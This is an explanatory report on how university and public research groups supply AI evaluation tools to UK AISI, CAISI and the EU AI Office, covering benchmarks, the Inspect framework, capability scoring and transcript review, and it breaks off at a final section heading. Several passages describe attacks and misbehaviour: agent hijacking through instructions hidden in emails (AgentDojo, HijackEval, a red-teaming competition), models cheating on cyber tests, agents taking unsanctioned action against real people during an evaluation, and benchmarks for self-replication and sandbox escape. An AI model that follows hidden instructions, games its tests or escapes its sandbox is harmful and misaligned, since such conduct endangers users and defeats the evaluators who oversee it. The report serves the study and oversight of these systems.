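# University and public research groups as suppliers of AI evaluation tools to government safety bodies

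## Who builds evaluation tools and which government bodies use them

AI evaluation means giving a model set tasks under controlled conditions and recording what it does. Developers evaluate their models partly to decide whether to release them. Governments evaluate models mainly to learn whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether the developers' safeguards against such uses hold. Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies for this work, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission has set up its AI Office. All of these bodies use some tests made by others. Some of those tests come from universities and public research institutes, which often publish them as research.

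### The parts of an evaluation tool

An evaluation tool is anything reusable for testing a model, from a list of questions to software that runs thousands of trials. Question sets are the simplest kind. The AI Security Institute's blog describes prompting a model with hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. Testing agents, which are models that take actions through software, requires more complex tools.

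Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly configured server. The task is a written instruction to find a twelve-character code in a protected file, together with the code itself, which the tester keeps as the answer. The environment is an isolated virtual computer containing the server, the file and one deliberate flaw, such as an administrator's password left in a public folder. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the instruction to the model, runs the command the model writes in reply and sends back the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit of, say, 50 commands. The grader then compares the submitted code with the stored one and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

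A set of forty such tasks with a fixed scoring rule is a benchmark. If the tester runs each task ten times, 120 successes in 400 attempts give a score of 30%. Few testers want to rewrite the logging, the scoring and the connections to each developer's models for every new benchmark, so most use an evaluation framework, which is general software that can run many benchmarks. Inspect, which UK AISI built, is the most important framework in government.

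Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. In summer 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the invented example, a model that happened to find the code in a stray log file would earn full marks without breaking into anything. Environments also leak information. In April 2026 the institute placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own platform, and the agent worked out the organisation's name and inferred a human operator's identity despite countermeasures. A score of 30% therefore describes a model together with a particular scaffold, environment and grader, so whoever builds those parts influences what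 a government concludes about the model.

### Three bodies and their powers

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced UK AISI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Its directors still used the new name at the end of November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its website describes it as a research organisation within the science department. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and no regulatory power, and developers did not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

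Access to models therefore depends on goodwill and can change quickly. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, as The New York Times reported. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned only after 17 days, during which the institute had no legal remedy.

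British politicians disagree about whether to create statutory powers for access to AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, lists the lack of such powers among the gaps in British regulation. A month earlier, the government had tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose of understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the detail left to secondary legislation. Whatever the amendment allows, a general testing duty looks unlikely for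 now. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected one in early December on the ground that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, in November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The model assessments it published up to summer 2026 use the abbreviation CAISI.

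CAISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary the wider American arrangement is, because the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the result is a licensing system in all but name.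 If so, the pressure on developers comes from the administration as a whole rather than from CAISI's own powers.

CAISI's position was unsettled in late 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a centre with no permanent leader, an informal reporting line to the White House and no recent publications. However, CAISI still publishes guidance, including a draft on measuring how far AI raises a person's abilities, which NIST lists as open for comment until February 2027. Congress had asked in August about the disappearance of a different kind of publication, CAISI's reports on particular AI systems. A university group can therefore still read and influence CAISI's methods,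 but it may not learn the results when CAISI runs the group's own test.

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and is the only one of the three bodies that can compel a developer to act. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern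 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The office has only begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The EU's legal authority had not put it ahead of the UK by then. UK AISI was testing Mythos in April, before the AI Office could demand anything. 高 recounts that in July a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

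Differences in government bodies' powers probably matter most to test builders when a government uses the score. UK AISI shares its findings with developers, who then try to fix the problem, and a rough measurement can be enough for that. A score that helps justify a fine or a recall has to withstand a legal challenge from the company, so a grader error that researchers would tolerate could make the case fail.

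### Who builds the tools

Government safety bodies use evaluation tools from five kinds of builder with different incentives: academic groups, non-profit evaluators, AI developers, commercial firms and the government bodies themselves. Academic groups are teams in universities or public research institutes, such as the Carnegie Mellon University group that published ExploitBench in May 2026. Both CAISI and UK AISI were using ExploitBench within weeks. Because academic groups depend on publishing, they have good reason to release a test and explain how it works, but less reason to keep it running afterwards.

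Non-profit evaluators specialise in measurement and depend on grants, donations or contracts. One example is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The AI Security Institute paid it to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work and how to evaluate the relevant capabilities.

AI developers build tests for their own models. They have the closest access to the models and the largest computing budgets, but also an obvious stake in the results. Sunak told The New York Times that companies cannot "mark their own homework", which is the standard objection to self-testing.

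Government bodies also build evaluation tools themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built many. It lists RepliBench and SandboxEscapeBench among its own benchmarks. RepliBench measures whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can break out of its isolated environment. UK AISI has also tested models on two custom-built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for rehearsing attacks.

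Commercial firms also sell testing and compete with universities for public money. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported an AI Office tender for outside contractors whose work would include developing evaluation tools. State bodies, developers and academic groups sometimes work together. UK AISI, for example, studied the poisoning of training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British public research institute.

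State bodies and universities nevertheless have a rough division of labour. The framework that government bodies use most is Inspect, which UK AISI released as open-source software in April 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including in the United States. Universities mostly supply the tests that run on such software. For its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI ran seven models through 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The announcement does not name the institutions or specify how many of the 19 they worked on, which makes the academic contribution difficult to trace.

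### Reasons for and against an academic supplier

The usual argument for going to universities is that they already employ specialists, such as people who have spent years on software exploitation or virology. UK AISI alone covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, and a unit the size of the AI Office's can hardly employ a specialist in every branch of each. Pay makes recruitment harder. The New York Times reported that UK AISI staff below senior level could earn up to £145,000, and that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. However, the list of benchmarks UK AISI has built itself shows that a well-funded government body can bring much of this expertise in-house, so the argument is probably stronger for CAISI, which has about $10 million a year, and for the AI Office.

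Academic groups also appeal to governments because they are more distant from developers. A government body that depends on a company's consent has some reason to avoid offending it, whereas an academic group with its own test can publish an unwelcome result, provided it does not need the company's models, computing credits or co-authors. However, suppliers do not control what a government does with the scores. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, NIST quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that they showed "American AI dominates". Academic partners had helped to build some of the benchmarks used to produce those results.

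Outsiders can inspect a published test, rerun it and find its mistakes. This is valuable because UK AISI keeps much of its research private and CAISI no longer releases its reports on individual models. But developers' training data may pick up published tasks and answers, a problem known as contamination, and a high score may then reflect memory. Some tests are also too dangerous to publish. For example, UK AISI's staff have tried to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, and the questions and successful answers in such a test are themselves hazardous.

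Concerns about secrecy overlap with concerns about physical and computer security. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It then tightened its test environments and acknowledged in October that work remained. A specialist state body that can lose control of a test in this way has grounds to be wary of running an environment written by a small university team, or of letting that team run dangerous tests on its own machines.

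Universities may also be too slow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and in May 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months. A benchmark that takes a year to design, review and publish could be too easy by the time it appears. Some academic groups appear to work faster than that, since two governments used ExploitBench within a few weeks of its publication.

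Maintenance is possibly a more stubborn problem. Developers change how outside software connects to their models, framework code changes, and users find faults in tasks and graders. Repairs are often needed after the research grant has ended and the student who wrote the code has left. UK AISI has kept extending Inspect, adding a toolkit for isolated environments in 2025 and, later, software for reading agents' transcripts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think turning Inspect into an industry standard would still take sustained government support. University benchmarks seldom have such support unless a government body takes over the code and repairs it for its own use.

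## What government evaluators have taken from universities

The best evidence that a government body has adopted an academic test is a published score, together with a description of the version and settings used, because a body can praise a test, link to it or fund its authors without running it. One of the fullest examples is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026). The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 three weeks earlier as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. In an appendix, CAISI explains who made each benchmark, what it contains and how CAISI scored it.

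Other evidence of government use is weaker. A modified copy of a test in a government code repository shows that staff worked on it, but not that they relied on the results. An entry in Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests that UK AISI opened in November 2024, shows only that somebody adapted the test to run in Inspect. A test's absence from published reports is also weak evidence that it wasn't used, because UK AISI and CAISI keep some of their testing private.

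### Nine benchmarks and their origins

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with four other models on nine capability benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models. The ExploitBench range covers only four because CAISI reports no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Who made it | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
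| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | Carnegie Mellon University | 21.4–57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Break into practice systems to recover a hidden string | CAISI, from an Arizona State University platform | 32–70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite command-line programs in another programming language | CAISI (private) | 41.7–80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in open-source software | OpenAI, from a Princeton University benchmark | 73.6–89.6 |
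| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | OpenAI | 73.5–83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | New York University | 90.4–95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve 30 competition mathematics problems | CAISI, from the OTIS Mock AIME | 97.1–100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve 55 competition mathematics problems | CAISI, from Princeton's mathematics contest | 95.5–97.7 |
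| SMT 2025 | Solve 58 competition mathematics problems | CAISI, from the Stanford Math Tournament | 95.0–98.7 |

Academic groups built only two of the nine benchmarks outright, ExploitBench and GPQA. Four more use university material: CTF-Archive, SWE-bench Verified and the Stanford and Princeton mathematics sets. The mathematics sets come from contests that the two universities host for school pupils, not from their AI research. CAISI attributes SWE-bench Verified to OpenAI alone, although OpenAI selected its problems from SWE-bench, an earlier and larger benchmark by researchers at Princeton.

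The number of benchmarks is a poor measure of their usefulness, because some of them barely separate the models. All five models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond and at least 95% on each mathematics set, and the gaps between them were often no larger than the measurement error. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with an error of about one point on each. CAISI therefore learned much more about differences between leading models from ExploitBench, a two-month-old academic benchmark, than from the far better-known GPQA. Of the tests with university roots, only ExploitBench and CTF-Archive left the strongest model much room to improve.

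### Forms of adoption

GPQA comes closest to being used as published. CAISI ran the Diamond subset and reported the percentage of correct answers. This subset contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Anyone else who runs the same questions can compare their results with CAISI's. For FrontierScience, a company's test, CAISI ran a ready-made version from UK AISI's library, which saved it the work of adapting the test itself.

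ExploitBench took more work to adopt. CAISI staff rewrote the published benchmark to run in the Inspect framework, adjusted Inspect's standard agent scaffold to match the official one closely, and allowed each model 300 messages per task. Rewriting a benchmark lets a government run every test with the same software and logging, but it can change the scores. CAISI also used ten of the tasks to study safeguards. It counted how many messages a model completed before the model or its filters refused to continue, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

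Private versions depart further from the original. CVE-Bench, from a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, tests whether an agent can attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. In a November 2025 post on cheating in its own tests, CAISI disclosed that it used a non-public version containing some of the public tasks and some private ones. Several models had passed tasks in this version without exploiting the intended vulnerability. The benchmark's developers had published fixes for such loopholes, which CAISI planned to adopt. A government that makes a private version can still benefit from the university's maintenance, but the university researchers cannot see the private tasks or check the scores.

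Universities sometimes supply only the problems from which a government body builds a benchmark. For CTF-Archive, CAISI picked 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles from Arizona State's cybersecurity platform. In these puzzles, the player exploits a weakness to obtain a hidden string. CAISI similarly assembled the mathematics sets from contest questions. The people who wrote these problems may never have had AI testing in mind. CAISI chose the scoring and describes the resulting benchmarks as its own.

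Tools built jointly with universities are the hardest to document, because NIST did not name the academic partners behind the private benchmarks that CAISI used on DeepSeek. In a better-documented collaboration, Gray Swan, a security firm founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, ran a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and will receive data, including the participants' attack strategies, to improve its own tests. UK AISI and several developers also took part in the research.

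### From AgentDojo to HijackEval

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The agent may follow it because a language model receives its user's orders and outside text as one stream of input. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, tests for this weakness in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate request with a malicious task hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

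In January 2025, CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, described its work with AgentDojo in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs, connecting the test to Inspect and adding malicious tasks. The new tasks covered running an attacker's program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. Staff then worked with UK AISI on attacks tailored to Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for AgentDojo's strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

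If CAISI had used only the original attacks, it would have badly overestimated the model's resistance. It also found that a single attempt per scenario can understate the risk. When staff repeated each attack 25 times on a selection of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The university had supplied a sound test environment, but its fixed list of attacks soon became outdated, and the two governments had to replace it themselves.

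The US institute released its modified code in February 2025. According to the official record of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, ETH Zurich's original now includes the new data-theft tasks and most of the bug fixes. Other AgentDojo users have therefore benefited from the government's repairs. UK AISI's library also has a public entry for the test, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which mentions the American additions and the joint exercise.

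In September 2025, NIST reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. CAISI had added phishing and malware tasks, among others, to AgentDojo, but NIST did not identify the test in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the evaluation used AgentDojo.

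By July 2026 CAISI was using HijackEval, a private benchmark that it says it created. CAISI says the agents work in a simulated workspace with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. The test covers four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instruction. For each combination, CAISI tries 31 publicly known attacks on a development set, picks the one that works best against the model and measures it on a separate test set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also runs an automated search for new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models.

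HijackEval resembles the 2025 work in its workspace setting, hidden tasks, tailored attacks and separation of development from testing. CAISI does not mention AgentDojo when it describes HijackEval, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that one derives directly from the other. Academic groups may therefore influence a government's private methods without receiving a citation they could show to a funder.

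### Turning task results into one capability score

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it can compare students who took different exams with some questions in common. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

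In the simple version that CAISI uses, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given gap in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI publishes capability on a stretched scale, like chess Elo ratings, on which a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10 and a gap of D points multiplies them by 10^(D/400).

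In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times (10^1.15) the odds of solving a given task. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61%, 93% and 99% of the time, respectively. The same gap in capability can therefore look large or small in raw percentages, depending on the difficulty of the tasks.

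Each of those two scores has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is roughly 420 to 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. That range does not cover faults in the formula. A single number for capability works well only if models differ mainly in general strength, so it poorly describes a model that is excellent at chemistry and weak at hacking. The formula also makes no allowance for lucky guesses, although a model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. CAISI chose the formula for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, and fits a separate score for cyber tasks.

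A university benchmark can gain or lose influence on CAISI's headline score when CAISI adds or drops other benchmarks. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Under this rule, a benchmark alone in its domain carries a fifth of the total weight, and one of four in a domain carries a twentieth.

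Older tests can still affect CAISI's overall score after CAISI stops reporting them separately. In November 2025, CAISI's results table for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking still included Cybench, a Stanford University collection of hacking puzzles, as well as CVE-Bench and the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. By July 2026, all four were gone from the main table. CAISI gives no reason, but seven models had scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, a range too narrow to distinguish them well. The four tests and two others still count toward the overall score as "historical benchmarks". In the GLM-5.2 assessment, that score used 15 benchmarks, these six and nine current ones. Older models' results on the older tests help CAISI place old and new models on the same scale.

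UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) instead estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. A time is easier to grasp than a score of 1260 points, but estimating it requires a human completion time for every task. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. CAISI's method needs only the models' own results, so CAISI can probably more easily use academic benchmarks that lack human completion times.

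### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way they had to host the model, they ran only two of their cyber tests: Carnegie Mellon's *ExploitBench* (2026) and a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones".

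Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (CAISI had reported 21% two weeks earlier). The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark's most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison covers what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

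The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score based on ExploitBench alone. Item response theory made this possible because other models' results had already established how difficult the tasks were. UK AISI and CAISI pointed out that Kimi K3's confidence interval was wider than the other models' because its score used only 41 tasks. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks but not for their narrow scope. All 41 concern flaws in one piece of software, so a model unusually good or bad at attacking browsers would get a misleading overall score even with 400 such tasks.

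The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step path from first access to full takeover, provides a partial check on ExploitBench's results. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading US models step 28.5. The models rank in the same order on ExploitBench, which makes its overall score more believable. But Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, despite never achieving arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. A government that had run only the university's benchmark would have missed this. The simulated network is an easy target, though, since it has no active defenders and was built with a route through it.

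UK AISI writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that it built the network, The Last Ones, itself, but it had commercial help. The security company SpecterOps, on its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes UK AISI thanking it for "designing and building the cyber ranges" behind UK AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps probably had a large part in The Last Ones, although that research used two ranges and UK AISI does not say in the quote which of them the firm worked on. Neither organisation mentions a university.

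UK AISI commissioned its own hacking puzzles for cyber testing before it began adapting public ones, a staff member recalls in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The institute expected to have only short periods of access to new models and wanted automated tests that would yield as much as possible in that time. It developed its advanced puzzles with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By July 2026 the collection had grown to 96 tasks.

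CAISI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately, which allows a rare comparison of the two approaches. CAISI used ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and its older cyber benchmarks, most of which have university roots, and judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI ran 70 of its own tasks and reached the same judgement in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). But on The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, it found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

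## Choosing an open-source evaluation framework

A group's choice of evaluation framework largely determines how much adaptation it leaves to a government user. CAISI could run FrontierScience without adapting it because UK AISI's library already had an Inspect version, but CAISI staff had to rewrite ExploitBench.

Inspect is the natural starting point for a research group that hopes a government safety body will use its tools. UK AISI developed it with Meridian Labs, which was founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. CAISI also runs evaluations on Inspect, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Universities and volunteers have built several alternatives, mostly for other purposes.

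### From prompt to score in Inspect

An Inspect test is a short Python program that defines a task with three parts. The dataset is a table in which each row holds an input (the prompt) and a target (the correct answer or grading guidance). The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending the prompt once or by running an agent over many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the target. Tests of agents also need tools, such as a command line, and an isolated environment (a "sandbox" in Inspect).

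The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, includes an example "capture the flag" test. Each row of the dataset contains a puzzle and its files, with the hidden string, or flag, as the target. Inspect creates a sandbox and copies the files into it. The solver, a built-in agent, prompts the model to explore the system and find the flag, and gives it two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. Inspect runs each command in the sandbox and returns the output until the model submits an answer. The model gets up to three attempts, but the run stops after 30 messages. The scorer marks the puzzle as solved if the flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer. Inspect saves the messages, commands and score in a log, which the tester can read in a web-based viewer.

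Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers and can also run models locally, so a tester can run the same task on another model by changing one option in the command. Testers can also replace the built-in agent with an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, or move the sandbox to a different system. A government body can therefore run a university's test on its own infrastructure without changing the questions or the scorer.

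Grading free-text answers needs particular care. Inspect can use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the target, and unless the tester names another model, the model under test grades its own answers. A group that publishes scores should state which model did the grading and how many attempts and messages it allowed the tested model.

### The Inspect Evals library

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples and grew into a shared library. Its size depends on whether one counts evaluations or tasks, because one benchmark can supply several tasks. Inspect's documentation cites more than 200 ready-made evaluations, while Inspect Evals' *About the Register* reports more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks.

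UK AISI, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, contributed to the early library. Volunteers did much of the work of adapting published benchmarks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one project manager oversaw five to ten volunteer engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan for adapting a benchmark, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan and then the code. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). It accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload logs that show them.

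The library stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. The maintainers found that they could not keep so many tests working together in one package, because each relies on outside software and the required versions may conflict. Reviewing every submission thoroughly also took too long. The maintainers replaced submission with a register that lists new tests, and authors keep the code in their own repositories.

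To enter the register, a group needs a public GitHub repository that users can install with standard Python tools. The code must declare Inspect as a dependency and define each task in Inspect's format. *About the Register* also requires fixed versions of any outside material, although the Inspect Evals user guide does not list this requirement. The group then submits a short file with a title, a description, the location of the tasks and the identifier of one exact version of the code. The identifier helps reproducibility because users of the register keep running that version until somebody updates the entry, even if the repository changes.

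Automatic checks confirm that the repository is public, the specified version exists and the entry is not a duplicate. Anthropic's Claude then reviews new entries and significant changes. It checks that each task exists and looks runnable, that the description matches the code, and that the code does not steal passwords or run a model's commands outside a sandbox. Human maintainers can overrule Claude's objections. The guide also directs authors to standards for validity and scoring, but entries no longer have to meet them. A listing is therefore evidence that a test can be found and probably runs, but it is little evidence that the test measures the right thing.

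The older reviewed tests had problems too. In an autumn 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact, which then managed the library, summarised detailed feedback from six UK AISI and two CAISI staff. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently because a tool was badly configured or a model had cheated unnoticed, so users repeated the quality checks themselves. An update to Hugging Face software had stopped some tests from working. Arcadia Impact attributed much of this to the original research code, whose developers had not planned for high-stakes testing before a model's release and had little incentive to do the necessary engineering.

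Governments use the library for checks as well as headline results. Arcadia Impact says some testers run the library's benchmarks to confirm that a new model is connected correctly before an official exercise, or to verify a surprising result. In its appeal, Arcadia Impact also quotes a UK AISI staff member who said CAISI based its version of Cybench, Stanford's hacking benchmark, on the library's version.

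### Reading transcripts with Inspect Scout and Transect

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, refused to try, or had a broken tool. Evaluators can look for the cause in the transcript, which records the model's messages and actions. CAISI had run too many models on too many benchmarks for staff to read every transcript, so it built an AI-based reviewer on Inspect to look for cheating.

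The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs developed Inspect Scout to analyse evaluation transcripts. A tester applies scanners, which are small functions that extract a particular signal from each transcript. Some match text patterns, while others put a question to a language model. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. If many runs contain attempts to use the same missing tool, adding it might reveal a capability that the original score did not reflect.

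A scanner can be wrong, so UK AISI advises testers to read some transcripts before designing one and to compare a sample of its results with human judgements afterwards. For a subjective question, such as whether an output was harmful, several people may need to label the sample. CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed to the joint paper behind this advice and influenced Scout's features. Groups that don't use Inspect can still use Scout, which also accepts transcripts from Claude Code, several commercial monitoring services and custom sources, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

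A list of flagged passages is not enough for very long runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a package built on Scout that arranges a whole run on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use (the amount of text the model generated) and messages from a human operator. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing at each stage. The evaluator defines the categories in a file that works for every test in the same family, and each label links to the relevant part of the transcript. University specialists could usefully write those definitions, since a software engineer may not know what the stages of good laboratory work look like.

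Pilditch and colleagues tried the package on a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The agent delegated work 79 times to other agents, which generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. The timeline showed mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses, which a single grade for the finished paper would not have shown.

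Transect can use one model as judge, repeat that model's judgement several times or collect judgements from several models. Agreement shows that a label is stable, but the judges may all make the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues say that only comparison with a trusted answer, usually a human expert's, can establish whether the label is correct. Running the judges again may also change the labels, so a group that relies on them should publish the stored judgements with the transcripts.

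### HELM, the Harness and COMPL-AI

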